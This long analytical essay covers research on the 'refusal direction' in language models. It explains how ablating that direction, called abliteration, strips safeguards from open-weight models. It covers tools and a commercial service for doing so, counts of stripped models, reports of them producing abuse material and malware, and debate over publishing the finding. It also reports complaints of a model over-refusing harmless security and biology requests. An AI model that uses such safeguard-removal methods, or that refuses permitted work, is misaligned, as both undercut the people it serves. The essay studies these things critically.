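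A cone on its own doesn't show that refusal has several mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. In the paper's experiments, ablating one refusal direction also weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. The paper therefore uses a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

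Several directions met the conditions and still affected refusal far more than random directions did. Each further direction had less effect than the one before. This may mean that a model has only a few such directions, or that the search gets harder as more conditions are added.

Ablating one direction could be enough to stop refusal even if refusal has several independent directions, because the model may refuse only when their combined strength is high enough. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to at least 5, and a harmful request produces 3 of each. Removing either signal leaves 3, so the model complies. An experiment that ablated only one of them would therefore seem to show that refusal has a single direction.

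Models may not ordinarily use all these directions, because a search for ways to change a model's output may find some that play little part in its normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that one of the independent directions was present on harmful requests, and that changing the text of a request could weaken it. But they did not establish what any of the directions represents. They also optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the original difference-of-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a more recent study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, says only that refusal "may occupy richer subspaces" than a single direction.

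### Recognising harm and still complying

The 2024 study left open whether its direction tracked the harmfulness of a request or the model's upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that models had answered and harmless ones that models had refused. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

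They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the short, fixed marker that follows it and prompts the model to begin its answer. At the end of the request, the requests that the model handled wrongly mostly grouped with others of the same kind, so a harmful request that the model answered looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the marker, they grouped by outcome, and the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model answered.

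The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction led to refusals of up to 94% of requests, and adding the refusal direction led to refusals of up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

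To find out whether the harmfulness and refusal directions work differently, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction started to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction made the models treat the request as harmful, it should have changed the answer too.

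This test is hard to interpret because a refusal might also begin with "No", so the refusal direction could simply be making that word more likely. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the direction mainly carries surface-level signals of refusal. The evidence for the harmfulness direction is also less general than their title suggests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models, in which adding a harm direction flipped 33% of the answers from a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 did not hold up in a stricter test against a random direction.

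The experiments support saying that a model "recognises" harm only in a narrow sense: its activations on a harmful request resemble those on other harmful requests, and changing them can change its answer to a question about harm. They do not show that the model is like a person who knows better and does wrong anyway, as the word can suggest. To refuse, the model must also use this information to decide how to reply. If something interrupts that step, the information stays in the activations but does not affect the reply.

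Some jailbreaks seem to work this way. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes and some scripted prompts weakened the refusal signal while often leaving the harmfulness signal high. This fits what Arditi and colleagues had found for the one suffix they analysed. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models complied but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. This agrees with the earlier evidence that post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it already represents.

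"Refuse" is the best short description of what the 2024 direction means in activations measured just before the answer. But refusal must draw on something earlier in the model's processing, and this may vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson looked for this earlier source in Olmo 3 by exchanging parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests. Exchanging the part that carried moral content reproduced 66% of the full exchange's effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seemed to depend mostly on a narrow signal of harm. However, the study used only 42 pairs, and its confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

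In Llama 3.1, by contrast, the corresponding figures were 79% for moral judgment and 85% for refusal, so its refusals appeared to draw on moral content much more broadly. Ablating its refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while ablating Olmo's barely affected Olmo's accuracy. The same method can evidently produce directions that are entangled with different things in different models.

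The preprint also complicates Arditi's suggestion that base models already contain the direction. In Olmo 3, the closest equivalent in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's direction. That is about twice Reblitz-Richardson's benchmark for chance, but still low enough to suggest that post-training created most of the chat model's direction. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues had found more continuity. Base models already refused fairly often, and directions from chat models worked in them. Both findings could be correct for the models studied.

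### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

All 13 models in the 2024 study answered immediately. Many newer models first write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that they then use to answer, so whether they refuse can also depend on what that passage says.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied a Llama model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning. It normally refused all 100 of their harmful requests. When they steered its activations away from refusal but kept its original reasoning, it complied with only about 40%. Steering had considerably more effect without the reasoning, so the written text had been contributing to the refusals. They also gave the model reasoning it had written under steering, this time with the steering switched off, and it complied with 48% of the requests. The text alone evidently had a large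 effect on whether the model refused, although the experiment doesn't identify which parts of it mattered.

The same study found that searching for stock phrases, an older way of counting refusals, recognised only 36% of the refusals in a sample of 50 hand-labelled answers. Arditi and colleagues had relied partly on this method. It may have worked well enough for the blunt refusals of 2024, but reasoning-model results that depend on it deserve suspicion.

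In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that a direction computed from a layer's full output still controlled refusal in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, even though this design might have scattered refusal too widely across the experts for any single direction to control.

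The signal was nonetheless spread unevenly among the parts of the model. A direction from a single expert, taken at the same place as the full direction, achieved on average 54% of the full direction's success rate. This figure probably overstates how much one expert contributes, because OLMoE complied with 64% of harmful requests with no intervention, which would count as 71% of the full result on this measure. Marbut and colleagues also found that the experts a model used more often for harmful requests were not reliably the ones whose outputs affected refusal. Here, too, detecting harm and producing a refusal may be partly separate processes.

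The model gpt-oss-20b is a useful test because it is a reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts architecture, but the evidence about it is mixed. Marbut and colleagues could change its refusals by intervening along one direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that changing its reasoning could turn compliance into refusal, and sometimes the reverse, in tests with seven and ten requests. These changes did move the activations along the refusal direction, but they moved them as far along about one in five randomly chosen directions. So intervening on a direction can control the model's refusals even if the model's own reasoning doesn't work through that direction.

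These internal differences may not show in a model's behaviour. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. Switching modes changed the rate at which they openly declined requests by at most 1.5 percentage points. Only the developers of the two closed models can check whether those models' refusals depend on one direction, several, or mostly on the written reasoning.

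The 2024 finding still describes newer chat models that answer immediately. Ablating one direction ended the few refusals that Olmo 3 gave in Reblitz-Richardson's tests, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the original method to Qwen3 8B. The finding also extends, with some scattering, to mixtures of experts. It is incomplete for models that reason before answering, though the best evidence for that comes from a single small model. Most of the 2026 studies used models with 7 to 20 billion weights, well below the 72 billion of the largest model tested in 2024, so they do not show whether refusal is as simple to control in the largest open-weight models.

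## How widely was the finding used to strip models, and with what harm?

Ablating one direction usually removed a model's refusals, so it made little difference to people who wanted this whether refusal has one direction or several. People were already removing refusals before the forum post of April 2024. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tracked altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and dates the first surge in uploads to the middle of 2023, around the release of Llama 2. Retraining was already cheap, and he cites one team that undid most of the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model for less than $200.

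The finding therefore added a method to an existing practice. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, describes this method as a way to avoid the cost of retraining.

### From forum post to commercial service

People began using the method within weeks of the post. They called it *abliteration*, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024, according to WXXI News.

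Sokhansanj's data cover stripped models of every kind. The number of new uploads grew fastest in the second half of 2024. Growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, which he attributes to a shortage of notable new models to modify. People who strip models seem to work on whatever good models are available. Llama versions were the most numerous overall, but the share based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Because uploads also jumped after major releases, we can't tell from their timing how much of the growth came from the 2024 finding.

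At first, abliterating a model took some programming skill and some care in choosing the direction. In 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free program that automates the work, and its popularity rose steeply from February 2026. He told the Financial Times that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Financial Times reporters used the program to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

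The companies involved didn't dispute any of this. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". GitHub, which hosts the program's code, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. Meta declined to comment. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts against such models only when users report them.

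By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models. They outnumbered models there stripped of safeguards by other methods, according to NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

Nearly all of these were files that users download and run on their own machines, which limits most people to fairly small models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large marketplace for online access to models.

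Around the start of September 2026, a Palo Alto company founded the year before and named after the method began selling access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published the original only the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" for offensive security work that other models decline. A spokesperson said its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

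Customers reach the service through a web browser or a programming interface, and they can add their own filters. The company was working on measures against violence but had no robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

A service like this puts a large stripped model within reach of people who have neither the hardware nor the skill to run one. But the company running it could also watch for misuse, turn customers away or shut the model down, which nobody can do when people run the model themselves. How much this helps depends on whether the company does these things, and without identity checks it can do little to keep out a customer it has banned.

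### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of stripped models range from a few thousand to more than 11,000 because researchers counted different things. The largest count is one of the oldest.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words that suggest a missing safeguard and, after filtering, counted 8,608 *repositories*, the folders in which people publish models. His search terms included "uncensored" and "abliterated" but also "roleplay" and "unlock". A model labeled "roleplay" because it plays characters well may still refuse harmful requests, and the search would miss a stripped model with an innocent name. The total therefore includes some overcounting and some undercounting, and no one knows which is larger.

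Because models' names can be misleading, Lin and colleagues looked at how models descend from one another. A model retrained on text with all refusals deleted probably doesn't refuse much, whatever its name. The researchers started with 1,218 models they had labelled as uncensored, mapped the links among 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, and trained a program to use the labels and links to predict which models were uncensored. It marked 11,598 models as uncensored.

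Lin and colleagues then checked 84 of these models at random and found that all were uncensored. This is good evidence that the program raised few false alarms, although it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5%, or some 400 models. The bigger problem with using the program's total is that they count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including one that never had them. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, which its French developer published without any moderation.

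| Source | Date of the count | Number | Unit | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 and May 2026 | About 600, then over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Leaves out models stripped by other methods |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found by keyword | Some keywords are very broad |
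| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models made with one program | The program's author supplied the figure |

Only the first row gives comparable figures for two dates, so only that row can be used to measure growth. Stripped models almost certainly did not become rarer between 2025 and 2026, although reading down the table as a time series would give that impression.

The number of separately altered models must be smaller than the 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted, though his data don't show by how much. People often publish compressed copies of a model, which need less memory, in separate repositories. One account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories (18.5%), and Sokhansanj describes such accounts as belonging to individuals who convert and host models systematically.

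Downloads are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million for the repositories whose figures were available, but nobody has a count of users. Hugging Face doesn't report how many different people downloaded the models, and a program that runs on rented computers may download the same model each time it starts. A hobbyist who starts 50 rented machines could add 50 downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves 10,000 customers adds one.

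Stripped models are easy to find, but they are a small part of what people download. One popular Qwen model with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million downloads, and all the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection together had only slightly more. Those repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face, and five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of their downloads.

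### Do stripped models answer?

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's claim. To test such claims, Sokhansanj put 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations, and most were plain questions with no jailbreak attempt. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models.

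The difference is large enough to hold up despite some weaknesses in the design. Most of the 20 modified models had no matching original among the five unmodified ones, so this wasn't a strict before-and-after test. One of those five, a small model adapted by DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, and without it the unmodified average falls to about 14%. The modified models had lost their safeguards in various ways, so the result doesn't show the effect of abliteration specifically. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 its judgments about compliance matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time. He had also revised the requests himself, so the figures depend on one person's view of what counts as unsafe.

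Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, compared six models with their abliterated versions. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI safety services and has an interest in the problem looking serious. Alice's staff abliterated the models and gave each version 110 requests about weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The originals consistently refused, while the altered versions answered between 96% and 100% of the requests. One Nvidia model that had refused every request refused none after it was abliterated.

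Many of these requests openly stated a criminal purpose, so a working safeguard should have caught them easily. They are a fair test of whether a model still has a refusal mechanism, but they don't show how the original models respond to criminals who lie about why they are asking. The benefit of keeping refusals depends partly on how the models respond in those cases.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026). The tests show that the models can be tampered with, but they don't measure how many people have done it or what those people did next.

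### Do the answers help an attacker?

Like the scores in the 2024 study, these tests measure willingness to answer, not whether the answers are useful. Measuring usefulness would require having experts check the answers and comparing them with what a competent person could find by searching for the same length of time. Orr writes that any teenager can now get detailed instructions for making a bomb or a drug. The test behind this claim shows that the models produce such text, but not that the instructions would work.

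Removing refusals also adds no knowledge to a model. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home graphics card, and models of this size make many mistakes on difficult technical subjects. A wrong answer about chemistry might waste the time of someone trying to make a poison, or injure them. The hosted service is more worrying in this respect because its model is far larger. Its makers advertise that the model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged, but the 2024 experiments found small losses on at least one test.

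For some kinds of harm, a model that is willing to comply can usually also help. A phishing email has to persuade its reader, but writing one doesn't require rare expertise, and most chat models write fluently enough. Sexual stories about children are harmful in themselves, so no later step has to succeed. When the Financial Times and Alice tested a modified version of Gemma 3, it wrote such stories, generated code to steal credit card details and answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors. The stories are direct evidence of harm, and the code may be too if it works. The answer about the gas is little evidence of harm until a chemist has checked it.

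In Sokhansanj's figures, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including phishing scripts, rose from practically zero in the unmodified models to over 75% in the modified ones. That rise is close to a measure of the danger for fraud, but a rise of the same size for biological or chemical weapons would not settle how dangerous the models are.

### What have people done with them?

The best evidence of actual misuse comes from Lin and colleagues, who searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. They also found 229 open-source projects on GitHub that used them. The applications offered erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and writing malicious code. Some of the role-play involved children. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

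These are deployed services with customers, so they are much stronger evidence than a laboratory test. But the researchers use "malicious" broadly. They count erotic role-play between fictional adults as well as malware, although such role-play is legal in many countries and some people would see no harm in it. The study also covers uncensored models of every origin, including those that never had safeguards, so it can't show how much of this activity depended on abliteration. It doesn't count victims or losses either.

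Lin and colleagues also read three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Experienced members were teaching newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to one another. There were few listings, but the teaching matters more because it suggests that at least some criminals find these models useful enough to teach others about.

Sokhansanj cites a more serious use, a demonstration in which researchers developed ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment) using both an uncensored model and a more capable one that still had its safeguards. A weak stripped model can therefore contribute to an attack that it couldn't complete alone. But the researchers were experts who may have been able to write the program without either model.

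The remaining evidence is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that several accounts on X claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was told about Weidmann's program. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, found a message in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a building. The message doesn't show that this person got a correct answer or meant to act on it.

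Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about their tone. Some respond to a bomb plan with cheerful praise, which he fears could draw an isolated person further into such a plan. The concern is reasonable, because encouragement can do damage even when the technical advice is wrong. So far it rests on what experts have seen in demonstrations, and Hunter presents the harm as a hypothetical, without a known case.

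The misuse of ordinary chatbots complicates all these comparisons. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence and to create fake sexual images of children. A crime committed with the help of a stripped model might therefore have happened anyway, through a jailbreak or a question that the safeguard missed. Attributing the harm to stripping would require evidence that the criminal had tried a normal model and failed. The closest case is the scam caller on the cybercrime forum, who asked specifically how to get round a model's safeguards.

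The shortage of documented cases is weak reassurance, however, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer. A person who used one to plan a crime would leave little trace unless the police examined the machine. There is good evidence that stripped models produce sexual content involving children and supply some criminal services. It is reasonable to suspect that they contribute to more fraud and hacking than anyone has recorded. These accounts contain no public evidence of a mass-casualty attack that depended on a stripped model.

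### The case for models that don't refuse

Some of the demand comes from people whose work resembles crime, such as security specialists, who may need to write a convincing phishing email or code that exploits a flaw to test a company's defences. Chat models often refuse to help with either. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests in cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo. A co-founder of the hosted service told TechCrunch that he wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers.

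SC Media reports that some security firms find stripped models valuable for advanced attack simulations, while others prefer to retrain existing models. Refusals get in the way of legitimate work, but a developer could check who its customers are and loosen the limits for those it trusts, instead of selling an unrestricted model to anyone with an account.

People who warn about stripped models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Hunter suggests that police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. They have said less about how often anyone uses the models in these ways. Research is the best-documented use, since experiments on the refusal direction required removing refusals, and Orr's team had to abliterate six models to show what abliteration does.

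Weidmann's argument is mainly political. He compares a language model to a search engine, an information-retrieval tool that criminals will sometimes use, as they use other tools. He is troubled that a "very small set of entities" decides what people may ask, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if powerful people have unrestricted models and everyone else doesn't, the existing distribution of power will become permanent. He is working to keep his program available in case hosting sites remove abliterated models.

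The developer Hartford, whose uncensored model was built with computing power paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a narrower argument in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. He says the base model already contains the information, so he separates the ability to follow instructions from the choice of what to refuse, and leaves that choice to whoever runs the service. On this view, a hospital and a game studio should each be able to set limits that suit them.

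Both arguments are persuasive about refusals that reflect contested values. Chinese rules require AI services to respect official positions on politics and social order, and some of Sokhansanj's requests would break those rules but be unobjectionable elsewhere. A historian who strips a Chinese model to ask about Taiwan harms nobody, and neither does a novelist who strips a model because it won't write a villain.

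These arguments are much weaker when the danger falls on other people. Someone who runs a model at home gets all the benefit of removing its refusals, but a fraud victim is harmed without having had a say in the decision. The comparison with a search engine also fails, because a search engine finds what has already been published, while a model can write a new phishing message aimed at one person. Hartford's division of labour depends on the person hosting the model to choose sensible limits, but the people most likely to cause harm will choose none.

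Weidmann's point about power is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if every refusal were wise. It is a reason to argue about who sets the limits and how the public can challenge them, but not a reason to have no limits. Even the company selling a model that "doesn't say no" evidently agrees that models need limits where child abuse and self-harm are concerned.

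## Was it a mistake to publish the finding?

People were retraining refusals out of open-weight models before Arditi and colleagues published, so their paper should be judged only on the harm it added. It almost certainly made stripping a model cheaper and easier, and it probably drew in people who would not otherwise have tried. But stripped versions of the popular models would probably have been available anyway. Publishing was therefore defensible, though some of the reasons the researchers gave at the time were weak.

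### The case the researchers made

The April 2024 forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* has a short section on ethics, where the researchers wrote that they did not view publication "as introducing new risk".

Their main reason was that retraining could already remove a model's safeguards. They cited two papers from 2023, one led by Xianjun Yang and the other by Simon Lermen, that had undone safety fine-tuning by training chat models further on harmful examples. Lermen's team needed less than $200. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) points to evidence that retraining on harmless material may also erode a model's safety, so a firm that adapts a model to summarise contracts might accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

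The researchers added that every chat model they tested had a public base model without safety training. This argument is weaker because a base model is a poor assistant, whereas a chat model stripped of its refusals still follows instructions, which is most of its appeal. The argument also depends on developers continuing to publish their base models.

In the post, the researchers also hoped that publishing another demonstration of how brittle safety fine-tuning is would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and motivate sturdier methods. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument. If everyone already knew that safeguards could be removed cheaply, the people who decide on releases had little to learn from another demonstration. If those people didn't know, then many people who might want to strip a model probably didn't either, and publication informed both groups.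 The researchers could reply that specialists knew and officials did not, and that a determined criminal would have found the specialists' papers. That seems right about determined criminals, but it leaves out casual users, who turned out to be numerous.

The full paper, which appeared in June, replaced the claim of "no new risk" with a more careful one. Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could remove the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $5 of computing, without further training. They conceded that this "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open-weight models, but maintained that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing them.

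They also wrote that the risk of misuse might be relatively low with the models of the time but could become significant as models improved. This qualification weakens their case somewhat, because nobody can withdraw a published method when the models get better. The Gemma 4 model that Weidmann says he stripped is much newer than any in the study. A full assessment in 2024 would have considered the models people would use the method on for years to come, as well as the 13 in the paper. But people can also strip newer models by retraining them, so improving models make publication look worse only to the extent that ablation is easier than retraining.

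### The supervisor's second thoughts

Neel Nanda, the paper's primary supervisor, returned to the question in a later review of the forum post. One mirror of the forum shows the review without a name or date, but there is little doubt about either. The reviewer says he supervised the paper within MATS, the research training programme where Nanda ran the project. He also mentions his shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", the subject of an essay that Nanda and colleagues published on 1 December 2025. The forum, LessWrong, reviews each year's posts mostly in December and January, about a year after that year ends, so the review most likely dates from the winter of 2025–26.

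Nanda writes that in 2024 he thought publishing was "clearly fine". He reasoned that anyone who cared enough to strip a model's safeguards would retrain it, and that for an open-weight model it takes only one such person, who can share the result with everyone. He now says, "I was wrong on that one". There was real demand for the method. He guesses that people, particularly those with little computing power, preferred it because it was easier and cheaper than retraining, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

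He has not concluded that publishing was a mistake. He still thinks that open-weight models stripped of their safeguards would have been available without the paper, and that its effect on research outweighs its other effects. By his account, the paper has more than 400 citations and inspired at least some research inside every frontier lab. For a time, when he asked people what had drawn them into the field, they often named the paper.

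Nanda's admission is compatible with his conclusion. He underestimated the demand for a convenient way to strip safeguards from models, but his remaining claim is about the supply of stripped models. The method's popularity does not show that such models were scarce before it.

His judgment that the research effect dominates is harder to check. He supervised the work, so he has an interest in the answer, although he is plainly willing to admit an error. Citations measure attention, and some of the citing papers may help attackers. Misuse on private computers leaves almost no record. Because the benefit is easier to see than the harm, his comparison favours the benefit regardless of which is larger.

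Nanda is more doubtful about the benefit that the researchers themselves had put forward. He thinks the paper probably did make people more aware that open-weight safeguards are fragile, but he doesn't know whether this changed anything. Developers have since continued to release capable models, including new versions of Google's Gemma. Some company may have held a model back because of the finding, but the decisions described so far include no public example.

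### What publication changed, and for whom

People could already strip a model's safeguards by retraining it, but publishing the finding may have made stripping possible for some people who couldn't retrain one. Retraining a large model takes much more computer memory than running it, and in 2024 Nanda suggested in the comments under the forum post that the new method might be better for people who could run a model but not train it. Because the method avoids training, someone with one home graphics card might be able to strip a model without waiting for someone else to do it.

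The fall in cost is the easiest change to measure. The two published estimates for a model with 70 billion weights are less than $200 for retraining and less than $5 for abliteration, the newer method. That is perhaps a fortyfold difference, though both figures are upper limits and come from different teams. The saving matters more to a hobbyist who strips every new model than to a criminal gang, which would hardly notice it. At those limits, a hundred models of this size would cost $20,000 to retrain and $500 to abliterate. Most of the models that people strip are much smaller, so the real cost would be lower for both methods.

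Whoever strips a model pays to do it, and everyone else can download the result for free. Lower costs therefore affect how many models people strip, and how soon after release, much more than whether the public can find a stripped version of a famous model.

This also shows where Nanda's original argument was wrong. One person is enough to strip a given model, but new open-weight models appear constantly, and each needs someone willing to do the work. If that work takes a lot of effort, volunteers will concentrate on the best-known models and leave many others alone, whereas if it takes minutes, someone can strip nearly all of them. Weidmann's 90-minute turnaround on Gemma 4 suggests how short the delay has become, although a model that famous would have attracted volunteers under any method.

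The skill needed to use the method fell later than the cost, and mostly because of other people's work. Weidmann's program, which removed most of the need for skill, became popular only in February 2026, almost two years after the forum post. The original publication evidently didn't make the method usable by everyone on its own, but it did give the people who wrote the later programs something to automate.

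Publication probably made the most difference by making people aware of the method. Zou's team published its jailbreak demonstration in 2023, but there is little sign that people who wanted stripped models used it, and even Arditi's team had missed it. The 2024 post announced the result in its title and linked to a demonstration that readers could run, and within weeks the method had a nickname and a following. The two releases differed in more than publicity, however, because the 2023 code covered only one prompt on one model. People may not have used it because they hadn't heard of it, or because nobody had shown that it worked reliably.

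Abliterated models were also more coherent than models steered by earlier methods, such as Panickssery's. But the practical alternative was retraining, and there is little evidence that the new method gives better models than retraining does. In the comments, a sceptical reader doubted that someone looking for the best way to remove refusals would choose this method. Nanda agreed at the time that it was not a big improvement on retraining, and said he would want more testing before claiming confidently that it was even cheaper.

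Nanda was impressed that people used the method. One of them was Lermen, who had helped show in 2023 that retraining removes refusals. He ablated the refusal direction from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to study how stripped models behave when they can act as agents, and had published tests of it within about two weeks of the forum post. He chose the new method even though he knew how to retrain the model. Arditi helped him, so the choice wasn't fully independent, but it suggests that even an expert was drawn to the method because it was convenient.

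### Would stripped models have spread anyway?

Uploads of stripped models grew faster after the finding was published in April 2024, as we would expect if publication had greatly increased the supply. In Sokhansanj's data, growth peaked in the second half of that year. But Meta had released Llama 3 only nine days before the forum post, and other strong open-weight models followed within months. The surge might therefore have happened without the finding, as the surge after Llama 2 did in 2023.

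There were about 600 abliterated models in 2024, and Nanda put the figure at about 5,000 in his review. Most of them therefore appeared after the total number of stripped models had grown fastest. Growth in that total had slowed by the summer of 2025, while abliteration was still spreading. One explanation is that people who would otherwise have retrained models were abliterating them instead. If so, many abliterated models replaced other stripped models and added little to the total.

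This explanation is tentative. Sokhansanj's data end in September 2025, and many of the 5,000 may have appeared in the few months after. His broad keyword search and Nanda's count also measure different things.

Suppose that without the finding, 1,000 people would each have retrained a model to remove its refusals. With the finding, 800 of them abliterate a model instead, and another 400 people do the same because the new method is easy. The site now lists 1,200 abliterated models, but it has only 400 more stripped models than it would have had without the finding (1,400 instead of 1,000). Attributing all 1,200 to publication would overstate its effect threefold. Nor can the effect be worked out from the total of 1,400 without knowing what the total would otherwise have been.

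By May 2026, Hugging Face hosted more abliterated models than models stripped of their safeguards by other methods. This shows that people had come to prefer abliteration, but not how many would have used another method if they had never heard of it. No one has published a monthly count of new uploads by method.

Counts of models also overstate the effect on users. Of the roughly 5,000 abliterated models that Nanda mentions, three had more than 100,000 downloads. Many of the rest may be copies or minor variants that hardly anyone runs. The most downloaded ones are probably versions of well-known models, which somebody would have been most likely to strip by retraining if the finding had not been published.

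Better evidence would come from measuring how soon stripped versions appeared. A researcher could take the most popular open-weight models released before and after April 2024 and record the time between each model's release and its first stripped version, made by any method. If that took only a few days in 2023, publication can't have shortened it by much. If it took several weeks in 2023 and a few hours by 2025, the finding is a plausible cause, though better retraining tools and a larger community of hobbyists would be too. The results still couldn't show whether people did any harm with the stripped versions they downloaded in the weeks gained by earlier availability.

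Someone else might also have published the same method within months. Panickssery was close to it, and so was Zou's team, which had already used projection to remove other concepts.

But the same history also gives reasons for doubt. Both had worked on the problem and stopped short of the result, and Nanda did not think it was a big deal even when he saw it. Experts can know everything they need to reach a result and still not reach it for a long time if they see no reason to try. Given how many people were working on steering models, it seems more likely than not that someone else would have found it within a year or so, but this is a guess that nobody can test.

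If the guess is right, publication brought the method forward by some months. Those months matter less than they would for a weapon or a disease, because people could already strip safeguards by retraining the model. But the published method is easier, so the months still carry some weight for anyone who thinks ease of use determines whether a crime is occasional or common.

### Releasing the idea and releasing the code

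In their forum post, the researchers linked to a notebook, a document containing a program that readers can run step by step, and described how to make the change permanent. They could have reported the experiments without including either.

Withholding the program would have slowed some people down, but probably not for long. The central operation is a short piece of arithmetic that a programmer familiar with language models could have rebuilt from the description. Nanda credits the method's popularity to libraries and tutorials that other people wrote. Those people would have had to start from the paper instead of a working example, which might have delayed them by days or weeks. Readers who couldn't program relied on these people's work either way.

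Code also has scientific value, because it helps show whether a failed replication is due to the finding or to the person repeating it. One reader, for example, had trouble reproducing the result on Llama 3. If researchers claim to control an important behaviour but withhold the means of checking, their paper deserves less trust, at least until someone independent has repeated the result. The researchers could have given the code only to reviewers and to other researchers who asked for it, but replication would have been slower and they would have faced some awkward decisions about whom to trust.

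The paper could more reasonably have omitted the permanent version of the change. It added little evidence about how refusal works, since the experiments on activations had already shown that one direction controls it. But it let people save an altered model as an ordinary file and share it, which is how nearly all the abliterated models have spread. Omitting it might have delayed this a little, with almost no loss to the science. Specialists would still have worked it out, because it follows fairly directly from the idea.

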